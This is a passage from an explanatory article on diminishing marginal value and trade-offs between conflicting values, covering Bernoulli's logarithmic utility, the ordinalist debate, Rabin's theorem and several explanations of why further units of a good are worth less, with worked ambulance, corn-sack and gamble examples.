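# Diminishing marginal value and trade-offs between conflicting values

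## What diminishing marginal value and conflicting values are

Diminishing marginal value means that each further unit of a good adds less value than the one before. A second winter coat is worth less to its owner than the first, and a tenth is worth very little. Economists usually call this diminishing marginal utility, where "utility" is a number representing how much satisfaction people get from something or how strongly they prefer it. Philosophers use the same idea in arguments about fairness. It also applies when values conflict, because people who cannot fully satisfy everything they care about have to give up some of one thing to get more of another. How much they lose by doing so depends on how quickly the value of each additional unit of each thing declines.

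Suppose a city council has to pay for both a museum and an ambulance service from a fixed budget. In this invented example, the first ambulance crew saves twelve lives a year because it goes to the worst emergencies. A second crew saves six more, a third saves three more, and a fourth saves one and a half more on average. The marginal value of a crew is the value that one more crew adds, given how many the city already has. Here it falls from twelve lives a year when the city has no crews to three when it has two.

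If the council plots total lives saved against the number of crews, the curve rises less steeply with each added crew. Mathematicians call such a curve concave. On a concave curve, the value of an amount halfway between two others is higher than the average of their values. Two crews save 18 people, for example, which is more than 16.5, the average for one crew (12) and three crews (21). Value is linear when every unit adds the same amount, so the curve is a straight line. It is bounded when it can never exceed some ceiling, however much of the good there is. A concave curve need not have a ceiling, as a comparison of three possible ambulance services shows.

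| Crews | Lives saved, linear | Lives saved, concave with no ceiling | Lives saved, concave and bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 24 | 17 | 18 |
| 4 | 48 | 24 | 22.5 |
| 100 | 1,200 | 120 | just under 24 |

A council that had only run between one and four crews could hardly tell the two concave services apart, but with a hundred crews the other service saves five times as many people as the bounded one. In the bounded service, four crews already save 94 per cent of the people that any number of crews could save. A value like this, which a modest amount of resources almost fully satisfies, is called satiable.

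The exchange rate between two goods is how much of one makes up for the loss of a unit of the other. If forty extra opening days at the museum would just make up for losing the fourth crew, the rate is forty days per crew. The rate rises as the council gives up crews. The second crew saves four times as many people as the fourth, so a council with only two crews left would want at least 160 days in return for one of them, and more if each extra opening day is also worth less than the one before.

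The elasticity of marginal value, η (eta), measures how fast marginal value falls as quantity grows. When the quantity of a good grows by one per cent, its marginal value drops by about η per cent. If η is 0, value is linear in quantity. An extra dollar is worth more to a household living on 20,000 dollars a year than to one living on 80,000: twice as much if η is one half, four times as much if η is 1, and sixteen times as much if η is 2. If η is constant, the total benefit from further income has a ceiling when η is above 1, but not when it is 1 or less. With an η of 2, the first doubling of a person's income gives half of all the benefit that unlimited further income could bring.

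### Money, satisfaction and instances

People use the phrase "diminishing value" for three independent claims. The first is that extra money brings a person less satisfaction the more they already have. The second is that extra satisfaction matters less morally when it goes to someone who already has plenty of it. The third is that each further instance of a good adds less value to the world, whoever enjoys it.

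The claim about money gives utilitarians, who rank outcomes by adding up everyone's well-being, a reason to share resources more equally. In his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*, the philosopher Derek Parfit described how this reasoning works. Resources benefit people less when they are better off, so moving resources to the worse off produces a larger total of well-being. On this reasoning, everyone's well-being matters equally, and the poor come first only because a dollar benefits them more.

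Parfit contrasted this with what he called the Priority View, on which benefiting people matters more the worse off they are, even if they are harder to help. Otsuka, in *Prioritarianism and the Measure of Utility*, quotes Parfit's formula for it: "utility has diminishing marginal moral importance". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025), a utilitarian adds up people's well-being, while a prioritarian applies a concave function to each person's well-being before adding up the results.

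An example that Parfit took from Thomas Nagel shows how utilitarians and prioritarians can disagree. A parent can move to the suburbs, which suits a healthy child, or to the city, where a seriously ill child can get treatment. In Parfit's numbers, the city gives the healthy child 20 units of well-being and the ill child 10, while the suburb gives them 25 and 9. The utilitarian picks the suburb, by 34 to 30. A prioritarian may pick the city, depending on how steep the discount is. If the moral importance of well-being falls with an η of 1, the suburb is still better. With an η of 2, the city is slightly better. (Both results assume that the well-being scale has a meaningful zero.) So saying that satisfaction has diminishing importance settles little without saying how fast it diminishes. Utilitarians object to any discount because they see no reason to count one benefit for less than another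 if both are equally good for the people who get them.

The claim about instances is different again. Suppose the city has nine museums of local pottery and opens a tenth. Visitors to the tenth may be no better off in life than visitors to the first were, and may enjoy themselves just as much. Someone who still thinks the tenth museum adds less to the world must have another reason, perhaps that variety is valuable or that duplicates are not.

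Each of these claims needs its own evidence. Even if a survey showed that rich people get little from an extra thousand dollars, it would not follow that the thousandth person rescued from a flood matters less than the first. The thousandth person gained nothing from the other 999 rescues, so those rescues do not reduce the value of being rescued to that person.

The claims can also be combined, which makes them hard for an observer to tell apart. If an official counts a dollar to a poor family as worth eight dollars to a rich one, that could mean the dollar buys the poor family four times as much satisfaction and the official counts that satisfaction double. It could also mean the dollar buys eight times as much satisfaction and the official is a plain utilitarian.

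### Bernoulli's rule

The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli gave the claim about money an exact form in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, published in Latin in 1738. Mathematicians of his day valued a gamble at its average payout. Bernoulli imagined a very poor man with a lottery ticket that has equal chances of paying nothing or 20,000 ducats. The average payout is 10,000, but Bernoulli thought the man would be wise to sell the ticket for 9,000, and that a rich man would be wise to buy it at that price. He concluded that the ticket's price is the same for everyone, but its utility depends on who holds it.

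He hypothesized that the utility of a small gain is inversely proportional to what the person already has. If x is a person's wealth and dx is a tiny addition to it, the gain in utility is b·dx/x, where b is a constant. Adding up these gains yields a logarithm, so every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility. This corresponds to an η of exactly 1.

Bernoulli considered a gambler who owns 100 ducats and stakes 50 of them on a fair coin toss. The gambler will end up with either 50 or 150 ducats, which is 100 on average, so the bet doesn't change the gambler's expected wealth. But if utility is the logarithm of wealth, the bet has the same expected utility as owning the square root of 50 × 150, or about 86.6 ducats, for certain. Taking the bet is therefore as bad for the gambler as losing more than 13 ducats. For a gambler who starts with 200 ducats and stakes the same 50, it is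 as bad as losing only a little over six.

The argument for the exact shape of the curve is weaker than the arithmetic. Bernoulli compared a man whose fortune is 100,000 ducats with one whose fortune is 100,000 half-ducats, and said that a ducat clearly means as much to the first as a half-ducat does to the second. This nearly assumes the conclusion, since it takes for granted that equal proportions matter equally. He also admitted exceptions, though he thought them exceedingly rare. For example, a prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs another 2,000 to buy his freedom may value the second sum more than a poorer man would.

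Other curves did equally well on the St Petersburg paradox, the puzzle that had prompted the paper. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize starts at one ducat and doubles with each extra toss. The average payout is infinite, yet no sensible person would pay even twenty ducats to play. On Bernoulli's rule, the game is worth about four ducats to someone who owns a hundred. His contemporary Gabriel Cramer had tried two alternatives in a letter of 1728. If utility follows the square root of wealth, the game is worth just under three ducats. If utility is bounded, so that money beyond about seventeen million ducats adds nothing, the game is worth thirteen. People's reluctance to pay twenty is compatible with all three curves, so it supports a concave curve of some kind but gives little reason to prefer one over the others.

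### What choices reveal about the curve

By the 1930s some economists doubted that the curve had any definite shape. Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part I*, built on an argument by the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, who had already given up the idea that utility can be measured. Suppose a person ranks five bundles of goods from worst to best. An economist can label them 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 1, 4, 9, 16, 25. Both series put the bundles in the same order and so predict the same choices. The steps are equal in the first series but grow in the second, and a third series could make them shrink. If choices among sure goods reveal only a ranking, then "each step is worth less than the last" describes only the economist's choice of labels.

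Suppose the city council ranks its budget options by multiplying the number of ambulance crews by the number of museum galleries. With four galleries, each extra crew adds four points, so the marginal value of crews does not diminish. A second council adds the logarithms of the two numbers instead, so each extra crew adds less than the one before. The two councils still rank all the options in the same order, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

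The exchange rate between the two goods survives this objection. Hicks and Allen called it the marginal rate of substitution and put it at the centre of their theory, because relabelling the ranking multiplies the marginal value of both goods by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged. They assumed that this rate rises as substitution goes on, instead of assuming diminishing marginal utility. It rises for both councils, since each starts with four crews and four galleries and wants one and a third extra galleries for losing one crew, then a further two and two thirds for losing the next. The objection therefore leaves most of the ordinary economics of trade-offs intact, but it rules out saying that a person's tenth unit is worth half as much as the fifth. *Cardinalist Manifesto*, a later attack on the ordinalist position, dates the height of the debate to the early 1950s, well after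 ordinalism's supposed victory in the 1930s. It argues that nearly all the utility functions economists call ordinal (good for ranking only) in fact measure more than a ranking.

Choices among gambles make the shape of the curve meaningful again. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out the method in 1944, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains it with three holidays. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. To measure how much they value Bangkok relative to the other two, an economist offers them a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and adjusts the odds until they are indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a three-in-four chance of Cardiff, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. The economist can still choose the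 zero point and the size of the unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, but can no longer square the numbers, because that would put Bangkok at about 0.56 and predict indifference at the wrong odds.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such a scale exists for anyone whose preferences meet four conditions. The person must be able to compare any two options, and if they prefer A to B and B to C, they must prefer A to C. No outcome may be so bad that the person would refuse every gamble involving it, however small its chance. Whatever two gambles have in common must not affect the choice between them. Many people break this last condition in experiments without seeming foolish, and no utility curve fits their choices.

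When the prizes are sums of money, a concave curve means that the person prefers a certain sum to a gamble with the same average. It does not prove that each further dollar brings less satisfaction, although Bernoulli read it that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives a counterexample with two coffee drinkers. One cannot stomach more than a single cup. The other enjoys every cup as much as the last but hates to risk a guaranteed cup. Both prefer one cup for certain to a coin toss between no cups and two, but coffee has diminishing value only for the first.

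There is also a quantitative reason to think that something besides satisfaction affects people's choices. The economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that if a person's choices fit such a curve, and they would refuse an even chance of losing 100 dollars or winning 110 at any level of wealth, they must also refuse an even chance of losing 1,000 dollars or winning any sum, however large. Hardly anyone would refuse all such bets. Rabin stated the conclusion in the title of another paper, *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, which he wrote about stakes of ten to a thousand dollars or even more.

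In *What's in a u?*, Alaoui and Penta (2025) try to separate the value of money from the person's attitude to risk without giving up the standard theory. They imagine an ideal second good that a person could trade for money under complete certainty. Those trades would trace out the curve of money's value. The curve inferred from gambles then combines this curve with the person's attitude to pure risk. Someone who values every dollar equally could still show a concave curve over gambles because they dislike risk. The separation is logically convincing, but it needs information that gambles over money alone do not supply, so estimates of η from such gambles cannot separate the two.

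Even a perfect measurement would describe one person at a time. Two people can have the same preferences about the three holidays, and about lotteries between them, while one would love Cardiff and the other finds it only the least bad option. Gambles therefore cannot establish whether a dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one, or whether satisfaction matters less when it goes to the fortunate.

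### Values that compete and values that are opposed

The museum and the ambulance service compete because each needs money that the other could use, but neither is harmed by the other's success in itself. If the city's budget doubles, both can have more. Two values are opposed when satisfying one directly frustrates the other. For example, some residents may want a statue in the main square to stay while others want it removed. Doubling the budget would not help them, because their disagreement is not about money.

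With a fixed budget, the two kinds of conflict can look identical, since a pound for the museum is a pound less for the ambulances. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would happen if resources grew. Another is to look at the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which no value can be advanced without setting back another. When values compete for resources, a city can fall short of its frontier through waste, and good management then helps everyone. When values are directly opposed, every outcome is already on the frontier, because any change that pleases one side displeases the other.

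Diminishing marginal value favours compromise between competing values, because the first portion spent on each does the most good. Spending everything on one value, which economists call a corner solution, gives up the valuable first portion on the other. Opposed values sometimes allow a compromise as well. If one group wants concerts in the square every evening and another wants silence, and each cares most about its first few evenings, dividing up the week may be tolerable to both. The statue doesn't allow this kind of compromise, because it either stands or doesn't, and half a statue would probably satisfy neither side.

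The same two institutions can compete for money and also have opposed aims. If the museum wants the street in front of it closed to traffic, and that street is the quickest way to the hospital, a bigger budget will settle the matter only if it pays for another road. Some people's values also concern what others get. A resident who opposes public funding for art on principle will object to the museum however well the city funds its ambulances.

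## Why further units of a good are usually worth less

There are at least five explanations of why a further unit of a good is usually worth less than the one before: owners put a good to its most urgent use first; appetites become satisfied; the senses register ratios better than differences; natural selection gave people a limited range of feeling; and a copy may add less to the world than the first thing of its kind. All five can be true at once, and they predict much the same thing for ordinary amounts of ordinary goods. They differ for quantities far beyond anyone's experience, where only some of them imply a limit on value. They also differ in whether they justify valuing a further unit less or only explain why people do.

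### The most urgent use comes first

In the invented city, the fourth ambulance crew saved fewer people than the first because the first crew had already gone to the worst emergencies. Carl Menger, in *Principles of Economics* (1871), based a theory of value on this kind of ordering. He imagined an isolated farmer with more than two hundred bushels of wheat. The farmer uses some to keep the family alive until the next harvest and some to keep them healthy. More goes to seed, beer and whiskey, and fattening cattle, and the last few bushels feed the pets. The bushels are identical, so each is worth the same, whether it becomes bread or pet food. According to the summary on mises.at, Menger held that a good is worth the least important satisfaction that depends on it.

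His follower Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk gave a similar example with numbers in *The Positive Theory of Capital* (1889). A farmer has five sacks of corn and rates the importance of each use for them from 1 to 10.

| Sacks owned | Use of the last sack | Importance of that use | All uses added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staying alive | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | Staying healthy | 8 | 18 |
| 3 | Feeding poultry for meat | 6 | 24 |
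| 4 | Making spirits | 4 | 28 |
| 5 | Feeding parrots for amusement | 1 | 29 |

If the farmer loses the sack he had set aside for his own bread, he eats the parrots' corn instead. Whichever sack he loses, he gives up only feeding the parrots, so each of the five sacks is worth 1 to him. If he owns three sacks, each is worth 6, and if he owns only one, he will not sell it at any price.

The same reasoning solves the old puzzle of why diamonds cost more than water, even though people need water to live. Böhm-Bawerk thought that earlier economists had compared whole kinds of wants when they should have compared particular wants. Thirst as a whole matters more than ornament as a whole, but hardly anyone would go thirsty for lack of one more glass of water. Menger made the point with food and tobacco. He rated the first satisfaction of hunger at 10 and the first smoke at 6. Once a person has eaten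 enough that more food rates only 6, the first smoke is just as important to them.

Given Hicks and Allen's objection, these numbers only rank the wants that the sacks serve. They show that the fifth sack serves a less urgent want than the fourth, but not how much less it is worth.

Because people put resources to their best uses first, further units are worth less even to someone whose final values (what they value for its own sake, not for what it brings about) are linear. A city council may count every life the same, but each further ambulance crew will still be worth less to it because the earlier crews go where they save the most lives. This is not irrational, and a council that ignored it would waste crews.

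How long the value of further units keeps falling depends on what uses remain for them. Böhm-Bawerk described a peasant who needs ten gallons of water a day. He cannot spare a gallon if his spring supplies ten or fewer, but he loses nothing by spilling one if it supplies twenty. Trade lets people replace an important good by giving up a less important one. When a thief takes a well-off man's only overcoat, the man buys another and goes without some luxury, so his health doesn't suffer. Trade also gives surplus goods a use, so a peasant who could sell his extra water would have a use for the eleventh gallon. Money can go to whichever use is most urgent, so it usually loses value more slowly than any one of the goods it buys.

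Putting a good to its most urgent uses first guarantees only that each use is no more urgent than the one before. It doesn't limit the good's total value. If a million people need the same two-dollar treatment, a charity does as much good by treating the last patient as the first. People also invent new uses, so a curve based on today's uses may understate the value of having much more of a resource later.

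### Appetites that fill up

Both Austrians also relied on the fact that enjoyment fades as consumption continues. Böhm-Bawerk observed that people have less appetite for the fourth or fifth course of a meal than for the first, and that a concert or lecture becomes uncomfortable if it goes on too long. Menger wrote that further helpings of food give less and less pleasure, then none, then pain, and eventually endanger the eater's life.

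The German economist Hermann Heinrich Gossen had already stated diminishing enjoyment as a law in 1854. Ludwig von Mises, a later member of the Austrian school, argued in *Epistemological Problems of Economics* that economists can derive Gossen's law without psychology. He held that the psychological law of satiation agrees with the economic law but is independent of it. The farmer's case supports him. On harvest day the farmer has eaten nothing from his new sacks, so he is as hungry with five as he would be with one. The fifth sack is already worth less because he plans to use it for something less important. A diner's appetite, by contrast, fades during the meal and returns by the next day.

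Physiologists explain hunger and thirst by set points, the levels of nutrients, water and so on that the body works to maintain. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, defined a reward as an outcome that fulfils a physiological need. They proved that, on this definition, seeking rewards is equivalent to keeping the body stable. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* describes the geometry of their theory, in which each quantity the body regulates is one dimension of a space and the animal's drive is the distance between its present state and the set point.

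Suppose an animal is three units short of food and four units short of water, so its straight-line distance from its set point is five units. The first unit of food brings it 0.53 units closer, the second 0.35 and the third 0.12, while a fourth takes it further away. If the animal were short of food alone, each of the first three units would bring it one unit closer. A set point therefore explains why a good stops adding value at some quantity, but it does not by itself explain why the value declines gradually before then, which depends on how the body combines its needs.

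Appetite depends on more than the gap between a present state and a target. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, which applies the theory to animals' craving for salt, notes that animals also seek nutrients before they urgently need them. People can also tire of one food while they still have room for another. *Subjective functions* (2025) cites a 1981 experiment in which repeated servings of a food made it less pleasant and led people to eat less of it. Psychologists call this decline sensory-specific satiety when it is greater for the food just eaten than for other foods. Variety can therefore restore enjoyment, which is why a guest who refuses more roast may accept pudding.

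Satiation gives the best grounds for confidence about quantities nobody has observed. We know without testing it that a guest served a thousand dinners in one evening would have no use for the last 990. An appetite with a set point reaches its limit at a finite amount, which is a stronger claim than economists usually build into their models. They often adopt the Inada conditions, which *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) explains with bread. A starving person gets an enormous benefit from the first crumb, and the benefit of another piece shrinks towards nothing as the supply grows towards infinity. These conditions are assumptions rather than findings, and they don't imply a ceiling on total value, because Bernoulli's logarithm satisfies them and still grows without limit.

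That limit applies only to one person on one evening, though. The same thousand dinners could feed one person for nearly three years if the food kept, or a thousand people tonight. Satiation is a good reason for the guest to stop eating, but no reason to think the food has lost its value for somebody who is still hungry. It is also hard to see what the set point would be for knowledge, justice or concern about strangers, so people who care about those things have no physiological reason to expect that they will ever have enough.

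### Ratios and the senses

In the nineteenth century the physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber found that the smallest difference in weight people can notice is roughly proportional to the weight they are already holding. Someone who can just tell 102 grams from 100 can just tell about 1,020 grams from 1,000. According to Cosmovisions' *A History of Science*, Weber's results drew little attention until Gustav Fechner revived them, confirmed them within certain limits and put them in mathematical form, which he called Weber's law.

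To get from noticeable differences to a curve, Fechner assumed that every just noticeable difference is an equal step of sensation, so the steps can be added. In *My own viewpoint on mental measurement* (1887), he held that all measurement, including measurement of the mind, rests on adding up magnitudes that people judge equal. If each step is a two per cent increase in weight, there are 35 steps between 100 and 200 grams and another 35 between one kilogram and two. On Fechner's assumption, sensation grows with the logarithm of the weight, the same formula that Bernoulli had proposed for the utility of money.

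Some economists concluded that diminishing marginal utility was a case of Weber's law. The sociologist Max Weber (no relation to the law) attacked this idea in a 1908 review of a book by the economist Lujo Brentano. *Max Weber on the Methodological Foundations of Economic Theory* (Csontos, 1998) sets out his objections. Max Weber doubted that one logarithmic curve could describe people's satisfaction with sausages, Tiffany vases and the services of priests. He also pointed out that Fechner began with an outside stimulus and asked what sensation it causes, whereas an economist begins with a need and asks what a person will do about it. In his view, the theory of marginal utility rests on the ideas of ends and means, and economists can do without Fechner. Two theories may have influenced each other without either being a special case of the other, as he thought was true of Malthus's and Darwin's.

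His objections are convincing against anyone who wants to derive all of economics from the senses, but they leave room for the more modest claim that people judge large quantities by ratio and that this affects what they are willing to pay or do. A donor may feel no difference between a programme that will save 10,000 people and one that will save 10,010, though the same donor would feel a great difference between saving nobody and saving ten.

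If that is the reason the last ten people count for less, the donor is making a mistake. People can't feel the difference between 1,000 grams and 1,010 by hand, but a scale will show that the extra ten grams weigh as much as any other ten. Similarly, people who know that they judge numbers by ratio can count instead of relying on how big a number feels. Perception can justify a discount when the good is itself a sensation, such as the brightness of a lamp or the sweetness of a cake. If doubling the sugar makes a cake taste only slightly sweeter, the eater gets only slightly more of what they wanted from the sugar.

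Weber's law also doesn't help much with quantities far outside experience. Taken literally, Fechner's formula puts no upper limit on sensation, because each doubling of a stimulus adds as much sensation as the last. But eyes and ears have physical limits, so a formula that holds for the brightness of a lamp may not hold for that of the sun. When people have never compared two quantities, the safest prediction from the law is that they will have a poor sense of the difference.

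### A limited range of feeling

Some economists have tried to explain biologically why feelings respond to quantity in this way. Rayo and Becker (2005), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, treated happiness as a measuring instrument that helps people choose between actions. They assumed two physical limits: happiness has a maximum and a minimum, because a brain has a finite number of neurons, and people cannot rank two options whose expected happiness is too similar. They asked which happiness function would lead to the largest harvest within those limits.

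An invented example shows how the model works. A gatherer can climb a tree that yields ten kilos of fruit on average or one that yields nine, and each yield is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one kilo. Happiness runs from 0 to 1, and the gatherer cannot notice differences below 0.05. If happiness rises evenly from zero kilos to a hundred, the two trees differ by only 0.01 in expected happiness, so the gatherer can only choose at random. Suppose instead that happiness is 0 below nine and a half kilos and 1 above. The better tree then has a 69 per cent chance of making the gatherer happy and the worse one 31 per cent, so expected happiness differs by 0.38, which the gatherer can easily notice.

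Rayo and Becker proved that a single step of this kind is the best function in their model. The step can be seen as the extreme form of an S-shaped curve, which is steep around a benchmark and flat on both sides. Netzer (2009), in *Evolution of Time Preferences and Attitudes toward Risk*, reached the related result that happiness should rise most steeply where people often have to choose and where mistakes do the most damage to survival and reproduction. His model also produces S-shaped curves that adjust to the environment.

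An S-shaped curve is concave only in its upper part. Below the benchmark, each further unit adds more value than the one before. If this account is right, each further unit starts to add less value once people are doing about as well as they expected, and small gains may mean almost nothing to someone far behind until that person nears the benchmark.

In the full model, the benchmark also moves with what the person can currently expect, because a gatherer with a fixed step at nine and a half kilos could not tell twenty from thirty. In Rayo and Becker's model, a person's own past harvests and the neighbours' present harvests raise the benchmark. The neighbours' past harvests lower it, so a permanent rise in their success hurts less over time. A moving benchmark fits reports that lottery winners are no happier in general than other people and take less pleasure in everyday events. *Subjective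 functions* groups these reports under the term "hedonic adaptation".

People judge wealth against what they are used to, and that benchmark moves, so the value they place on more wealth today is an unreliable guide to its value later. Because there is a limit to how happy a person can be at any moment, a large fortune may now look no better to them than half of it. Once they are used to living near that level of wealth, the difference may matter a great deal. The curve may flatten at high levels of wealth only because those levels are far from the person's current benchmark.

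Other evolutionary models are based on population growth rather than feelings. Suppose one inherited trait gives its bearers three offspring each in good generations and one in bad generations, while another always gives 1.9. If good and bad generations alternate, the variable trait averages two offspring, but over two generations it multiplies the population by only three, while the steady trait multiplies it by 3.61. Long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of the number of offspring, so selection can favour people who treat gambles as Bernoulli recommended. *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* (2021) finds that logarithmic utility is best if everyone must have the same attitude to risk. But a population with mixed attitudes grows about two per cent faster per generation, so there is no single correct utility curve even in this model.

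Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, treat the neuroscience-inspired models and the population models as two separate approaches. This separation makes sense because the neuroscience-inspired models deal with how feelings respond to success, while the population models deal with which gambles a lineage can survive.

All these models try to explain why people value things as they do, but it is doubtful that they justify it. Burnham and Phelan (2023), in *Biological welfare economics*, argue that natural selection shaped all human emotions, including what economists label utility, solely to make people behave in ways that raise their relative reproductive success. If so, the shape of the curve is evidence about which choices mattered to hunter-gatherers, but poor evidence about what is worth having. Utility could level off while value keeps rising, just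 as a voltmeter's needle stops at the end of its dial even if the voltage keeps rising. But if someone wants to promote happiness itself, a limit on how happy a brain can be does limit how much good further resources can do for its owner, though not how much good they could do for others.

### Copies of what already exists

A town library's first copy of a novel lets people read it, the second shortens the queue, and the fiftieth would probably sit on the shelf. Each copy adds less here because the most important uses are met first. People who say that copies add less usually also mean that part of a thing's value lies in there being something of its kind at all. Böhm-Bawerk remarked that a collector values the only specimen of a class far more than one of a dozen, and he explained this by the wants that each specimen satisfies. Someone who believes variety is valuable would say that the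 twelfth specimen also adds less to the world, not only to the collector.

Duplicates can lose value quickly even if nobody is bored by them. Suppose a person cares only that a poem survives, and each manuscript has an independent one in ten chance of burning. One copy gives the poem a 90 per cent chance of survival. A second adds nine percentage points, a third adds 0.9, and no number of copies can raise the total above 100 per cent. The chance of survival is a concave, bounded function of the number of copies, so the person has good reason to care less about each further manuscript.

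When things are similar but not identical, how far their marginal value declines depends on how finely people divide them into kinds. If all string quartets are of one kind, the world may already have most of the value they can add, but if each quartet is its own kind, the ten-thousandth good one may add as much as the first. Experiments can't settle how to divide them, because the disagreement is about value, not about what listeners feel.

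This is the only one of the five explanations that applies directly to final value, so it would justify a discount if it were true. The evidence for it is mainly people's judgements about examples, which boredom can distort. A critic who has visited nine museums of local pottery may be a poor judge of the tenth. A fairer test is whether the tenth still adds less when none of its visitors have seen the others. The explanation also seems wrong for goods that matter because of who receives them, such as the thousand rescues from a flood. However, some philosophers hold that near-duplicate lives add less to the world (see the section on additional lives).

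### When further units are worth more

Many goods don't fit the ordering of uses, which assumes that each unit can do some good by itself. A household with one kitchen range has no use for a second, as Böhm-Bawerk noted, and half a range is no use either. In his example, the first fireplace in a room is worth 200 and the second nothing, with no values in between. The owner will therefore stop at one fireplace even if the last units of the other goods they buy are worth only 100 or 120.

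Whether marginal value appears to rise or fall can depend on the size of the unit. The farmer's first sack contains just enough corn to keep him alive until the next harvest. With only half of it he would starve a few months later, so the second half is worth far more to him than the first. The table starts at 10 and falls only because it counts in whole sacks.

Other goods have thresholds because their units work only together. The last ten metres of a bridge make the rest of it usable. A full course of antibiotics may cure a patient, but too few tablets may leave them with more resistant bacteria. Böhm-Bawerk worked out the value of a missing part of a set. If three goods are worth 100 together, and two of them can be replaced for 10 and 20, the one that can't be replaced is worth the remaining 70. Thresholds can also make a division of resources that looks sensible disastrous, as a later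 section explains.

Each new item in a collection can be worth more to the collector than the last, while duplicates are worth less. A collector with eleven of the twelve stamps in a series will often pay more for the twelfth than for any of the others, because it completes the set. The same collector may pay almost nothing for a second copy of one of the eleven.

Further hours spent on a skill can become more valuable because practice changes the person. A beginner's first hour at the piano may be tedious and the five-hundredth a pleasure, because by then they have learned to play. Knowledge often works similarly, since a person who has read ten books on a subject can get more out of the eleventh. Satiation may still set in within each day's practice, so the value of playing can fall over an afternoon even while it rises over five years.

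In addiction, what people choose can differ from what they enjoy. *Subjective functions* reports the hypothesis that people who become less sensitive to a drug take more of it to compensate. Demand for the drug then grows even as each dose gives less pleasure. An economist who looked only at purchases would think that the drug had become more valuable to the user. That might be correct in one respect, because a dose that stops withdrawal symptoms can help an addict more than the first dose helped a new user, although it only relieves a need that earlier doses created.

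Status depends on what other people have. If a resident wants the largest house on the street, extra rooms are worth little to them until one more would make the house larger than the neighbour's, and that room is worth a great deal. The neighbour loses the status the resident gains, and nobody gains status if everyone adds a room, so the value of each extra room to the resident is a poor guide to its value to the street as a whole.

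Most of these increases come early and then give way to the usual decline. A second bridge beside the first is worth less, another stamp adds little to a complete series, and even good pianists eventually improve more slowly. Addiction and status are less predictable. An addict's tolerance can keep rising, and neighbours can keep building bigger houses, so there may be no quantity at which the person has enough.

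## How to measure how fast value falls

To estimate how fast the value of further units falls, economists mainly look at which gambles people accept, how happy people with different incomes say they are, and how much people would pay for things. Most published values of η are for income or wealth and may not hold for anything else.

### Choices among gambles

Researchers can estimate η by finding the value that would explain people's choices between a gamble and a sure thing. In *Preference Parameters and Behavioral Heterogeneity*, Barsky, Juster, Kimball and Shapiro (1997) asked more than 11,000 Americans, most of them in late middle age, to choose between two hypothetical jobs. One guaranteed their present income for life, and the other had an even chance of doubling it or cutting it by a third.

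People with an η of 1 would take the new job as long as the possible cut was less than a half, because for them a doubling and a halving cancel out. With an η of 2, the cut would have to be less than a third. Nearly two thirds of the respondents refused even when the possible cut was a fifth, which implies an η above 3.76. If an η of that size described how fast the value of money falls, doubling someone's income would reduce the value of a further dollar to about 7 per cent of what it was before. But the question set a familiar, safe job against an unknown one, so many people may have refused simply because they disliked the change or the risk.

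Small bets give results that are much harder to believe. Rabin's theorem, mentioned earlier, shows why, and a rough version of the proof needs only arithmetic. If a person refuses an even chance of losing 100 dollars or winning 110, the 110 dollars they might win are worth no more to them than the 100 they might lose, so the average dollar won is worth at most ten elevenths of the average dollar lost. On a concave curve, the last dollar won is worth no more than the average dollar won, and the last dollar lost is worth at least as much as the average dollar lost. Marginal value must therefore fall by at least one eleventh over the 210 dollars between the worst result and the best.

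If the person would also refuse the bet when 210 dollars richer, marginal value falls by at least another eleventh, and so on for each further 210 dollars. After a hundred steps the person is only 21,000 dollars richer, yet a further dollar is worth less than one thirteen-thousandth of what it was. Any gain, however large, therefore adds no more value than 2,310 dollars would if each were worth as much as a dollar is now. Losing 1,700 dollars would take away more value than that, because each dollar lost hurts more as the person gets poorer. They must therefore refuse an even chance of losing 1,700 dollars or winning any sum, however large.

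Rabin's more exact proof lowers the loss to 1,000 dollars. He also showed that someone who always refuses to risk 100 dollars to win 105 must refuse to risk 2,000, no matter how large the prize.

Rabin's argument also works if a person refuses such bets only below some level of wealth, which matters because a millionaire would hardly care about 100 dollars. He considered a person who refuses to risk 100 dollars to win 105 only while their lifetime wealth is below 350,000 dollars, and assumed nothing about their choices above that except that the curve stays concave. With 340,000 dollars, this person must still refuse an even chance of losing 4,000 dollars or winning 635,670.

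Rabin explained why people refuse small bets but accept large ones by loss aversion, a tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. If a dollar lost counts twice as much as a dollar won, a person will refuse to risk 100 dollars to win 110 on a coin flip but will risk 1,000 to win 2,500. This is true even if each extra dollar they win is worth as much to them as the one before.

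Gambles are therefore a poor way to find out how fast the value of money falls. With small stakes, the estimate mostly measures how much people dislike losing. With large stakes, it is less absurd but still includes people's attitude to risk. An insurance company can use a curve estimated from gambles, without adjustment, to predict which policies people will buy, but a council can't use it that way to work out how much more a hundred pounds would do for a poor household than for a rich one.

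### Reported happiness

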